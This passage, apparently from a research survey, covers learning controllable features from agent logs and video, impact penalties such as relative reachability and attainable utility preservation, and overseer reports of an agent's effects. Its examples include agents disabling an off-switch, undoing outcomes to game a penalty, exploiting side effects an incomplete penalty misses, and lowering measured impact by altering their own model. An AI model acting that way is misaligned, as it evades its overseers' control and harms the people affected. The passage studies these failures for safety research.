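π(a | s, e) · T(s′ | s, a) · T_e(e′ | e) · q(o′ | s′, e′).

As in the derivation for AC-State, the last two factors cancel when we divide by the total over all actions b:

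P(a | o, o′) = π(a | s, e) T(s′ | s, a) / Σ_b π(b | s, e) T(s′ | s, b).

The exogenous state e still appears in the policy. It is guaranteed to drop out only if the policy gives the same action probabilities for every value of e. Lamb and colleagues call such a policy endogenous, and the proof for AC-State requires one.

Looking several steps ahead adds a second reason the television can be mistaken for something the robot controls, because the robot's later actions also depend on the television. Suppose the robot stands still during advertisements. If it has moved one pace in five steps, and an advertisement was on for the last four, it must have moved on the first step. A picture that shows how long the advertisement has been running therefore helps to predict the first action.

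Seitzer and colleagues' test avoids this problem over one step by conditioning on the full present state, but it needs a policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen. If the robot always does the same thing in the same situation, the second image adds no information about the action, so even the robot's own position appears to be outside its control.

### Logs from capable agents

The television beside Lamb and colleagues' robot arm could not mislead their model in this way because the arm moved at random. When they used planned exploration in the mazes, they made the first action of each plan random and trained the network to predict only that action. The rest of the plan depended on the learned features, and they acknowledge that errors in those features could make the policy depend on exogenous noise.

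Logs from a trained agent usually violate the requirement, because training makes an agent's actions depend on whatever matters for its task, and much of that is outside its control. A good driver stops at red lights, and a good player of the fruit-catching game moves towards the fruit. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* cites an argument from Dipendra Misra and colleagues (2024) that experts would not base decisions on noise. That is plausible for leaves in the wind, but drivers do respond to traffic lights, which also count as exogenous if they change regardless of what the driver does and don't physically limit where the car can go. The paper suggests that including whatever experts respond to in the features may be useful, since it may also matter for later tasks. This is a good reason for keeping the traffic light in features used for planning, but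 it would be an error to list the light as something the car controls.

The problem is smaller when other visible changes already reveal the agent's action. This is presumably why Rakelly and colleagues' features did not include the fruit even when the data came from an expert player. In the robot's case, the television helps identify only the three actions that leave the robot in place.

### Inferring actions from video

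The problem gets worse when nobody recorded the actions. Video of people and robots is far more plentiful than logs that include actions, so researchers have tried to infer the missing actions from the video.

A latent action model does this with two networks. An inverse model receives two consecutive images and outputs a short list of numbers z, the "latent action". A forward model receives the first image and z, and predicts the second image. Both networks train to reduce the prediction error

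L = ‖ô′ − o′‖²,

where ô′ is the predicted image. Because z is too small to hold the whole second image, the hope is that it will hold only what the first image can't predict, namely the agent's action. LAPO, a widely used model of this kind that Dominik Schmidt and Minqi Jiang introduced in 2023, is the starting point for most of the work below. Researchers typically train a policy to imitate the latent actions, then use a small number of recordings with true actions to translate z into real commands.

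But the loss doesn't specify whose actions z should represent. If a video shows two identical robots, nothing in it shows which one is the agent. Misra and colleagues used this ambiguity to prove that, in general, no method can efficiently learn the endogenous state of an exogenous block MDP from video without action labels.

### When the larger change wins

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, worked out what happens when both networks are linear. They write the next observation as

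o′ = o + q + ε,

where q is the change that the action causes and ε is every other change. The inverse model computes z = Co + Do′, and the forward model predicts ô′ = Ao + Bz, where A, B, C and D are matrices that the model learns. Substituting gives the error

ô′ − o′ = (A + BC + BD − I) o + (BD − I)(q + ε),

where I is the identity matrix. Training can always choose A to make the first bracket zero. If the changes are uncorrelated with the present observation, the loss becomes the average of

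‖(BD − I)(q + ε)‖².

Because z has few dimensions, BD can preserve only a few directions of change. The loss is lowest when BD preserves the directions in which the sum of q and ε varies most, regardless of whether the variance comes from q or ε. The model is therefore performing principal component analysis on that sum.

Suppose each observation consists of the robot's position and the television's brightness. At each step, the robot moves one unit left or right at random, so the change in its position has a variance of 1. The brightness independently rises or falls by two units, so its change has a variance of 4. Let z be a single number that can record only one of these changes. If z records the robot's step, the forward model can't predict the brightness, and the loss is 4. If z records the change in brightness, the model can't predict the robot's step, and the loss is only 1. Training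 therefore leads z to record the brightness, and the "latent action" contains no information about what the robot did. If the brightness changed by half a unit instead, the variance of its change would be 0.25, and z would record the robot's step.

In a real image, the variance also depends on how many pixels change, so z is more likely to encode changes on a large television than the movement of a small robot. If z were two numbers long, it could encode both changes, but someone would still have to work out which part was the action.

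Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with eight-dimensional actions. When the effects of other agents had half the standard deviation of the controllable changes, the model learned the controllable changes first. It learned the other agents' effects first when their standard deviation was twice that of the controllable changes, and no size of z excluded them. Sensor noise did little harm because it adds the same variance in every direction, which doesn't change which directions have the most variance.

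Data from a capable agent cause a different problem, because if the agent's action follows predictably from what it sees, the forward model can predict the action's effect from the first image and z need not encode it. In the simulations, z held less information about the action when the policy was more predictable. That leaves z to encode the random part of the agent's behaviour and anything else unpredictable in the scene, such as the television.

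### A few true actions

*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) tested deep networks on the Distracting Control Suite, in which simulated bodies run, hop or walk in front of changing videos while the camera shakes and the body changes colour. The study used four tasks with 5,000 recordings each, and scored each method against a policy that had learned by imitation from all the true actions, which would score 1.

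LAPO did worse than simply imitating the few recordings that had true actions. The researchers then made four changes:

- The inverse model looked up to ten steps ahead.
- z grew from 128 numbers to 8,192.
- The forward model predicted features instead of pixels.
- Random shifts, rotations and changes of perspective altered the training images.

Together, these changes made a probe's predictions of the true action from z eight times better. Task performance at most doubled, and was only slightly better than imitation from the labelled recordings alone. When the researchers also used those labels, which covered about 2.5 per cent of the data, to train the latent action model, performance rose 4.2-fold on average, to a score of 0.44. The scores may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tuned the latent action models using true actions for the full dataset.

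AC-State relies on a tight bottleneck to remove the television, but LAPO improves with a larger z because its loss rewards information about every pixel, not just about the action. A tight bottleneck in LAPO removes whatever explains the fewest pixels, which may be the action. Nikulin and colleagues therefore advise against restricting z to a short list of codes when training on real-world video.

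Even the version trained with labels still encoded things the agent doesn't control. A decoder could reconstruct the background videos from its image features, while a multi-step inverse model trained on true actions ignored the videos. The labels made the latent actions more useful for imitation, but this benefit didn't carry over well to new bodies. When the researchers trained the model on three of the four bodies and tested it on the fourth, it did no better than imitation from the labelled recordings of the fourth body.

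### Copying the next frame

*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, from May 2026, explains how the background gets into z. The forward model receives the first image and z, but not the second image, so anything new in the second image's background can reach it only through z. The paper proves that in the linear case, if the background varies enough, every z that minimizes the loss contains information about the next background.

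The researchers tested a trained model on real videos of a robot arm and on edited copies in which a different arm performs the same actions. They gave the inverse model the original first frame and the edited second frame, then gave the forward model the original first frame and the inverse model's output, z. If z described only the action, the prediction would show the original arm. Instead it looked like the edited frame. On a standard scale of image similarity, the prediction matched the original second frame 7.3 decibels worse than an ordinary prediction did, but it matched the edited frame only 1.9 decibels worse than when the model was given edited frames throughout. The test is artificial, because an arm never changes its appearance between two frames of a normal video, but it shows that z encoded what the next frame looked like.

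The paper analyses three kinds of remedy. The first replaces the pixels with features from a vision model that responds less to the background. The second needs two recordings of the same movement against different backgrounds, and trains the model to use the z from one to predict the next frame of the other. Only what the two recordings share, which is mostly the action, helps with that prediction. The third trains z to predict something that the background hardly affects, such as the true action.

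All three remedies helped on the real robot videos. Without a remedy, the error in predicting the arm's movement from z was 0.42, where guessing the average scores about 1. The error fell to 0.36 with paired recordings, 0.32 with the vision model and 0.12 with true actions. But none of the models predicted the arm's rotation or the opening and closing of its gripper better than guessing the average. The arm picks things up with its gripper, so even the best of these latent actions omitted much of what matters for the arm's effects on objects.

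The gains were also modest on a running task from the Distracting Control Suite, where the normalized score rose from 0.05 to between 0.15 and 0.18. The best result came from predicting optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the image, which a pretrained network can estimate without labels. But optical flow is a doubtful guide to control, because a moving picture on a television also has it.

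### Outlining the agent

Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, limit the prediction error to the agent's own pixels. A person draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and a pretrained segmentation model, which traces the outlines of objects, follows it through the video. This gives a mask M that is one on the agent and zero elsewhere. The loss is

L = ‖M ⊙ (ô′ − o′)‖² / |M|,

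where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and |M| is the number of pixels in the mask. The networks still see the whole image, but encoding the television no longer reduces the loss.

The researchers compared their method, MaskLAM, with earlier methods on the Distracting Control Suite and on robot-arm tasks with background videos. The action error is a probe's error in predicting the true action from z, and lower is better. The other scores measure success relative to the expert that recorded the data. All the methods used some true actions at the end to translate z into commands.

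| Method | Extra information while learning z | Action error, Control Suite | Score, Control Suite | Action error, robot arm | Score, robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | none | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| LAOF | optical flow and masks | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| MaskLAM | masks | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Nikulin and colleagues' method | true actions | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

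Training with masks recovered the action about as well as training with true actions, and did better on the robot arm. True actions still gave a much higher score on the Control Suite. Fechner and colleagues suspect this is because latent actions trained with action labels hold up better when the policy drifts into unfamiliar situations. Even when the masks were shrunk or expanded by up to three pixels, the action error stayed below that of every method without action labels.

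A mask can still let some exogenous changes through. If the television lights up the robot's body, the changes in light fall inside the mask. The Control Suite has a version of this problem because the bodies change colour.

The main drawback for our purposes is that a mask covering only the robot leaves out the objects it moves. The loss then doesn't train the model to represent a box that the robot pushes, unless the box changes how the robot itself moves or looks. Including the box in the mask would fix this, but someone would first have to know that the robot can move it. The method therefore removes the television from the features but may also lose the robot's effects on other objects.

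### Comparing two agents

*Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* introduces CRAFT, a method that compares videos of two agents that behave differently in the same environment. Features the agents control should change differently in the two sets of videos, while other features should change in the same way. CRAFT needs neither recorded actions nor a mask.

Suppose two robots each stand at the button with the lamp dark. The first presses it 60 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. We get an equal number of image pairs from each robot and have to guess which robot a pair came from. A pair in which the button goes down is three times as likely to have come from the first robot as from the second. The television doesn't help us guess if it is bright 30 per cent of the time for both robots, because a pair with the button down and a bright picture then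 has a probability of 0.18 for the first robot and 0.06 for the second, which is still a ratio of three.

CRAFT trains a network to estimate the logarithm of this ratio for each pair of consecutive images. All the videos start from the same endogenous state, so their first pairs fall into groups with different ratios, one group for each possible next state. CRAFT then takes the videos that reached each of those states and groups their next pairs in the same way. If a classifier can't tell apart the images that two groups lead to, CRAFT treats both groups as reaching the same state.

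The researchers tested this on a toy problem where each observation had 128 binary components, one of which was the controllable state. With 500 videos from each agent, the learned encoders were 86.4 per cent accurate. Accuracy rose to 97.7 per cent with 1,000 videos and above 99.9 per cent with 5,000. A simpler method chose the components that best identified the agent from a pair of images. Its accuracy fell from 87.4 to 82.1 per cent as the data increased, because the researchers had included distractors designed to mislead it.

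The guarantee requires the two agents to behave differently in every endogenous state. If both robots always leave the tap closed, their videos don't show what the tap does. Small differences in behaviour also take a lot of data to detect. In the simplest version of the problem, halving the difference between the policies quadruples the number of videos needed.

CRAFT can also produce false positives, because its proof assumes that exogenous changes follow the same probabilities in both datasets. If one robot's owner watches films and the other's watches football, the television is a strong clue to which robot made the recording, and CRAFT could mistake it for something the robots control. The proof also assumes that the policies ignore the exogenous state, so the robot that stops for advertisements is still a problem.

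### What the household robot's owner could use

The robot's log records its commands, which are the action labels missing from other people's videos. A method can train on these labels instead of on every pixel, so a large moving background need not dominate what it learns. For example, Byrd and colleagues' CF-JEPA still planned well with dozens of moving rectangles in view.

But action labels don't solve the problem in the Bayes calculation, which already assumed that the log contained every action. In Nikulin and colleagues' tests, a multi-step inverse model ignored the background videos, but the agents that recorded the data presumably hadn't been responding to those videos. If the agents had stopped whenever an advertisement appeared in the background, the video would have helped predict their actions, so training would have favored keeping information about it.

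Randomizing actions addresses this directly but requires control over the robot while it collects data. Adding a little random noise to each command, as AFFECT does, is enough for a method that averages the relation between the noise and each change. It isn't enough for an inverse model, even one trained to predict the noise instead of the command. Such a model has to separate the movement caused by the noise from the movement the robot would have made without it, and the television helps predict the latter.

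Replacing some commands entirely with random ones is safer for an inverse model. If the robot picks an action at random on one step in twenty, a log of 14,000 steps contains about 700 random actions, or 100 of each kind. Those actions don't depend on what the television shows, so representing the television doesn't help a one-step model trained only on those steps to predict them. For a model that uses observations ten steps ahead, the robot would have to act at random, or at least ignore the television, for all ten steps.

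However, the owner can't randomize every action. Turning the tap at random would flood the cellar, and moving at random near the vase could break it. For the actions with the worst consequences, the log may contain only what the robot chose to do.

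## Limiting side effects with learned features

The household robot's owner can't list everything the robot should leave alone. An impact penalty could make the list unnecessary. With one, the robot receives at each step

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}),

where r is the reward for its task, s′ is a baseline state (such as the one that would have followed a no-op), d measures how far the actual state departs from the baseline, and β sets the scale of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prefer a penalty to a strict rule because a large enough reward can outweigh it. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, but a robot crossing a room can afford to walk around a vase.

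Researchers developed the two best-known versions of d in small grid worlds, where the agent knows the whole state. A robot with a camera would have to calculate them from learned features, so the penalty could miss changes to anything those features omit.

### Counting the states that remain reachable

One simple choice of d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

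R(x; y) = max_π E[ γ_r^N ],

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a number no greater than 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty could then be 1 − R(s; s′). But once the robot has broken one vase, it can't return to the baseline at all, so the penalty is already at its maximum and breaking another 99 vases costs nothing.

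Relative reachability instead averages the loss over every state x:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 ).

Suppose γ_r is 1 and a shelf holds many vases, each either whole or broken. Breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two puts three quarters out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. Each additional broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. After ten, the penalty is about 0.999, so breaking ninety more adds less than 0.001.

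Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in a grid world where a box stands between the agent and its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out again. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box sideways and can still move it afterwards. Either way, the agent ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state. The agent with the simple penalty therefore took the short route, while the agent with relative reachability took the longer one.

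The calculation requires the reachability of every state from every other state. The household robot's room with one box has 79,200 states, which makes about 6.3 billion pairs.

### Preserving the ability to earn other rewards

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid the pairs with a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies some auxiliary rewards, R₁ to R_N, which the agent does not pursue. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most discounted reward of type R_i that the agent could collect by taking action a in state s and then pursuing R_i alone. The penalty is

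PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op) |,

and the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s), where SCALE(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, no-op).

Dividing by SCALE stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ plays the part of β.

The auxiliary rewards can be random. Broken factory equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer should have specified, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue that one too. In a grid world much like the one with the box, five random rewards were enough.

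Relative reachability counts only losses, whereas this penalty also counts gains. Turner and colleagues were thinking of an agent that someone is about to switch off. Disabling the switch would make the agent better able to do almost anything, and a penalty on losses alone would allow it.

The scale of the penalty matters as much as what it measures. In these tests, reaching the goal ended the episode and any chance of further auxiliary reward, so the penalty for finishing equalled SCALE. Finishing was therefore worth 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1. When λ was too low, side effects returned. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a designer who lowers λ in steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*,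 Overman and Bayati (2026) introduce a recent method derived from this one, which replaces the Q-values with overseers' scores and adjusts λ after each observed loss.

### Baselines, delays and tidying up

The starting state is the obvious baseline, but using it makes the agent responsible for all changes, including those it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer, who eats it. Agents with this baseline and either of the two measures took the sushi off the belt, because many states can't be reached once the sushi is eaten.

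The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves it alone. But this baseline can fail when the belt is carrying a vase towards a fall and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so a whole vase counts as a deviation. Under many versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, even though the designer wanted it saved. Undoing an outcome to get closer to the baseline is called offsetting.

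The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with a no-op at that step only, starting from the agent's current state. The agent receives one penalty for lifting the vase off, and putting it back does not avoid any penalty. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. One step after the household robot opens the tap, the cellar is still dry, as it would be after a no-op. By the time the cellar floods, the water is already running in the baseline too, so comparing the two states never shows a difference in the cellar.

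The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. A model simulates a long run of no-ops after the action and another after the no-op, and the penalty compares the outcomes. Attainable utility preservation needs rollouts too, even though Q-values look ahead, because Q-values are calculated as if the agent will start pursuing the auxiliary reward at the next step. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that someone will switch off unless it disables the switch within two steps. If the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, discounted by 0.996 per step, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although the real difference is 250, because the agent would be switched off if it kept doing nothing.

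Rollouts create a new problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a robot that has to open the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot receives the stepwise penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door later. After that, the default outcome is a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, the robot has an incentive to leave the door open, because closing it would save the vase and be penalized as a change relative to doing nothing.

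The 2020 paper recommends returning to the inaction baseline, in which the vase is whole, so the robot has a reason to close the door. To stop the robot from undoing its task, the designer would have to keep rewarding it for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that such a reward might be large enough to outweigh the penalty, that many tasks have no final state, and that a robot still collecting reward has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is unsolved. A good baseline would have to separate the consequences of the task from the side effects of carrying it out, and no existing baseline does.

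A no-op can also be a dangerous default. Krakovna and colleagues point out in the 2018 paper that a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so an agent driving the car would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the car is wrecked in the baseline anyway.

In *Conservative Agency*, only the version with a stepwise baseline, rollouts and a penalty for gains passed all five tests. That agent planned with a perfect model of its grid world, and Krakovna and colleagues also used one to predict the effect of a no-op. The household robot would have to learn its model.

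### A test in the Game of Life

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. In SafeLife, an agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy the cells beside it. It earns rewards for making patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but they are fragile, and damage to one can spread. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. The best score is zero, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4.

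Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used this benchmark for the main test of attainable utility preservation with a learned representation. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder then learned to compress each recorded game screen to a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. A network learned the Q-values for this reward over a million steps. Finally, the agent learned its task with the penalty in place.

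The table compares this agent with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the standard agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Making patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Making patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Making patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about equal |

The method did worst when the task was to remove red cells, where it prevented only a quarter of the damage. A cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state prevented much more damage on that task, but the agent using it earned less reward. The crude penalty suits levels where nothing moves by itself. When cells appeared at random, the agent using it usually earned no reward.

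The results also depended on which levels the researchers happened to generate. In separate runs on the easiest task, the same settings left just over half of the standard agent's side effects, instead of 28 per cent. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked less well than one, which surprised the researchers. Longer encodings mostly led to more side effects, and the agent stopped moving when λ was large. Most tests used levels the agent had trained on.

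Turner and colleagues trained this encoder to reconstruct images, not to find what the agent controls. In the household robot's room, the single number such an encoder produces might well describe the television. They also tried a random weighting of the pixels in place of the encoder. This worked nearly as well on the task where cells appeared at random, but it achieved little on two of the other three, so the learned number did contribute something. The experiment shows that a penalty based on a very crude learned feature can prevent a good deal of damage, but it does not show whether controllable features would do better.

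Learned features might help. An auxiliary reward that depends only on the television adds nothing to the penalty if its Q-values are exact, because the television behaves the same whether the robot acts or not. Learned Q-values, however, will contain errors, which would add to the robot's penalty. Features that leave out the television would remove this source of noise.

Approximation made a 2020 method by Krakovna and colleagues less effective at preventing side effects. The method rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks within reach. When this reward was calculated exactly, the method prevented every side effect in three grid worlds. When a network estimated the reward from five-number summaries of the states, the agent caused an average of 0.12, 0.22 and 0.53 side effects per episode, compared with 1, 1 and 2 for agents without the method.

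### A channel that the features omit

The argument against relying on controllable features has two premises about the penalty and two about the robot:

1. The penalty depends only on the features. If an action leaves their present and future values as a no-op would have left them, it costs nothing.
2. The features omit some of the robot's real influence.
3. Some of the robot's possible actions do harm only through what the features omit.
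4. The robot chooses whatever gives the most reward after the penalty.

The first three imply that some harmful actions carry no penalty. Together with the fourth, they imply that the robot will take such an action whenever it yields more reward than the alternatives.

The tap example shows how large the error can be. Suppose each auxiliary reward is 1 on every step when some condition holds, with a discount factor of 0.996 per step. Suppose also that the robot can't stop the water once it has entered the pipe, or pump out the cellar afterwards. The table gives the penalty for opening the tap under three auxiliary rewards, before dividing by SCALE.

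| Condition | Q(s, no-op) | Q(s, open) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box stays where it is | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| The tap's handle is closed | 250 | 249 | 1 |
| The cellar is dry | 250 | 10 | 240 |

If the features describe the box but neither the tap nor the cellar, then |Q(s, open) − Q(s, no-op)| = 0. Adding a feature for the handle hardly helps, because the robot can turn the handle back at the next step. The flood incurs a large penalty only if a feature describes the water. The ten-step delay does little harm here because exact Q-values include future effects, but a robot that had to learn those values would face all the difficulties with delays described earlier.

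Now suppose the robot needs water to mop the floor. It can push the box aside to reach a sink, for a reward of 10, or use the tap, which floods the cellar, for a reward of 8. Without a penalty, it uses the sink. If moving the box carries a penalty of 5 and flooding the cellar carries none, the sink is worth only 5, so the robot uses the tap. An incomplete penalty can therefore be worse than none, because it pushes the agent towards side effects that aren't penalised.

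The second premise is the empirical one, and earlier sections gave several reasons to accept it, including that influence can be indirect, delayed or never observed. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise similarly conclude that a planning model learned from data may lack the vocabulary to describe a side effect, in which case nobody can tell the planner to avoid it. They argue that safety methods built on learned models will be inadequate unless the models include more of an action's effects than a particular goal requires. Turner and colleagues also note in the SafeLife paper that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect.

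The fourth premise needs a qualification. A robot can exploit the gap without knowing about the cellar, but only if it has a use for the tap. Otherwise, the missing feature may never matter.

### Measuring abilities instead of effects

A defender of attainable utility preservation could dispute the third premise. The method measures what the agent can do, so it doesn't need a feature for each kind of damage. If the flood cut the power to the robot's charging dock, the robot would soon be unable to do anything. Nearly every Q-value would fall, including the one for keeping the box in place, so opening the tap would incur a large penalty even though no feature described water.

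SafeLife offers some support for this. Preserving the agent's ability to control a single number protected many of the green patterns on the screen, even though one number can't describe them all. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers the attainable value of most rewards, so almost any single reward can be used to detect the damage.

The reply works in the room, though, only if the flood affects the robot and the network that estimates the Q-values has learned that it does. A flood that happened once in training, or a power cut that came an hour after the robot touched the tap, would probably leave the estimates unchanged. And if the flood ruins only the owner's belongings, even perfect Q-values stay the same. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes more generally that both this method and the future-task method protect the agent's own options.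 Klassen and colleagues favour counting what other agents can still do, but the robot would then need a model that connects the tap to the owner's cellar, which it lacks.

Conversely, Naiff and Goel (2023) observe in *Low-impact agency* that a powerful enough agent could change the world drastically and still be able to achieve its other goals.

### Air molecules and poisonous gas

Another reply is that a useful penalty has to ignore most of what the robot affects. Every movement stirs the air. If the features included the position of each air molecule, most randomly chosen auxiliary rewards would be about air, and the penalty for crossing the room would be far larger than the penalty for breaking a vase. Lindner and colleagues describe environments where small disturbances grow, so the agent either does nothing or, if λ is low enough to let it move, is free to do harm. Naiff and Goel repeat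 an example in which an agent's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets, which would displace far more mass than killing everyone.

An encoder that learns from camera images leaves out air molecules, which is desirable. It would also leave out poisonous gas, which is hard to see too, even if a cleaning robot had filled the room with it by mixing the wrong two products.

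The robot controls both air currents and gas, but methods for learning controllable features can't tell which of them people would mind. An inverse model leaves out both because they don't help predict the robot's actions, regardless of whether they matter to anyone. Victoria Krakovna said in an interview on the podcast AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human preferences. She suggested that the preferences could enter through the representation itself or through the weights given to different outcomes. For the robot, this could mean fitting a gas sensor and adding an auxiliary reward for clean air, but someone would first have to recognize that gas might be a problem.

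Alexander Turner, who was first author on both papers on attainable utility preservation, once required that an impact measure give roughly the same score to the same actions with the same effects, however the agent represents the world. He later stopped endorsing the list of criteria that included this one, but it is still reasonable for an owner to want it. Measures calculated from learned features don't satisfy it. The tap, for example, scored 0, 1 or 240 depending on which features supplied the auxiliary reward.

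Relative reachability has the same weakness even when nothing is missing. Suppose a robot breaks a vase. If the encoder has one code for the whole vase and one for the broken vase, half the codes become unreachable and the penalty is 0.5. If the encoder also records which of four ways the whole vase is facing, four of the five codes become unreachable and the penalty for the same action is 0.8.

The representation may also change while the robot is in use. Naiff and Goel point out that as an agent's model of the world improves, its estimate of impact may diverge from what people mean by "impact". They add that an agent able to alter its own model could lower its measured impact by doing so, and that there is little research on either problem.

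### A combination that seems untested

Searches of the preprint literature found no study that used an inverse-dynamics encoder, or one that separates controllable from uncontrollable factors, in an impact penalty. Three studies come closest. Byrd and colleagues separate the two kinds of factor to make planning robust to distractors, but their objective doesn't penalize side effects. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, a 2020 study that also used SafeLife, trained a separate safety agent on the benchmark's own side-effect signal, which a household robot wouldn't have. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes work by Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) in which an agent learns from the order of its observations which actions it can't reverse, and then avoids them. This could protect a vase the agent can see, since whole vases come before broken ones, but not a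 cellar it can't see.

AC-State and relative reachability would be easy to combine, because AC-State already produces a map of codes and relative reachability needs little else. But AC-State's guarantee doesn't cover irreversible changes, and its bottleneck would probably discard information about a vase that rarely breaks. Relative reachability calculated on that map would then not penalize the irreversible damage it was designed to prevent.

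Attainable utility preservation would be easier to test, because a researcher could swap the encoder in the SafeLife experiment without changing anything else. An encoder trained on one-step action prediction might do badly there, because it could infer the last action from how the view shifted and from the cells next to the agent, while much of the damage to green patterns spreads later and farther away. A multi-step encoder would be more likely to represent that damage. The test would be even more informative if some of the fragile patterns lay outside the agent's view, because the benchmark could then count damage that was missing from the encoder's input.

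## Telling an overseer what an agent affects

An impact penalty uses learned features automatically while the robot is choosing its actions. The owner could also read the features to find out what the robot has done, for example in a daily report of everything the robot affected. To rely on this report, the owner needs it to leave out very little, raise few false alarms and describe things in familiar terms. It should also make clear what is uncertain, and it has to stay correct when the robot or the house changes.

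### What the report would have to get right

A report can have high average accuracy and still leave out a serious effect. If the robot acts 10,000 times in a day and one action starts a flood, a report that never mentions floods is correct for 99.99 per cent of the actions. Most of the probe scores in earlier sections are also averages over ordinary situations, so a method could score almost perfectly and miss every flood.

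When the events a monitor looks for are rare, false alarms can also outnumber real ones. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless actions would raise about 100 false alarms that day and at most one real alarm. Suppose Chuck and colleagues' interaction detector kept its 7 per cent error rate, for both interactions and non-interactions, in a house where only 1 per cent of cases were interactions. Only about 12 per cent of the interactions it reported would be real.

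Most encoders output numbers without names, so even if ACF separated the factors perfectly, someone would still have to work out that feature 3 is the lamp. A probe can help, but training one requires labelled examples of the quantity, and people won't label things they haven't thought of, such as a cellar. Labels can also be wrong. For example, CF-JEPA's "uncontrollable" label was wrong for some information about the block.

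If the report doesn't mention the cellar, the owner needs to know whether the robot left it alone or the method failed to detect a change. An encoder gives no sign that it has dropped the cellar. The proof for AC-State assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't provide an error rate for a real log. Testing could provide one, but to be 95 per cent confident that a method misses fewer than 1 per cent of floods, a tester would need to see it catch 299 out of 299. A simulator can produce that many, but the result then applies only to simulated floods.

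The features can also go out of date. If a plumber connects the tap to a different pipe, the robot affects something new, but its encoder stays the same. Nikulin and colleagues' latent actions, for example, were of little use on a body that the model hadn't trained on. Someone has to notice the change and retrain the encoder on a fresh log, preferably one with some random actions, because a capable robot's habits can make the television look controllable.

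### Estimating empowerment from transcripts

An overseer might settle for a simpler measure, such as a single number for how much influence an agent has. Empowerment is the usual candidate. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) estimates a version of it for language model agents, which read text and choose actions such as clicking a link or calling a software tool.

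Instead of taking the maximum mutual information over all ways of choosing actions, Song and colleagues use the actions that the agent tends to choose, and call the result effective empowerment:

E(π) = average over states of I(a_t ; s_{t+k} | s_t),

where π is the agent's policy and k is a random number of steps, with smaller numbers more likely.

The true states are hidden behind text, and different sentences can describe the same state. The estimator, called EELMA, therefore uses a pretrained language model to convert each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same position get similar lists. It then learns to pick out the observation o* that really came later from others drawn from different transcripts. It does this once with the agent's action as an input and once without. With enough data, the two scores approach

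log P(o* | o, a) / P(o*) and log P(o* | o) / P(o*).

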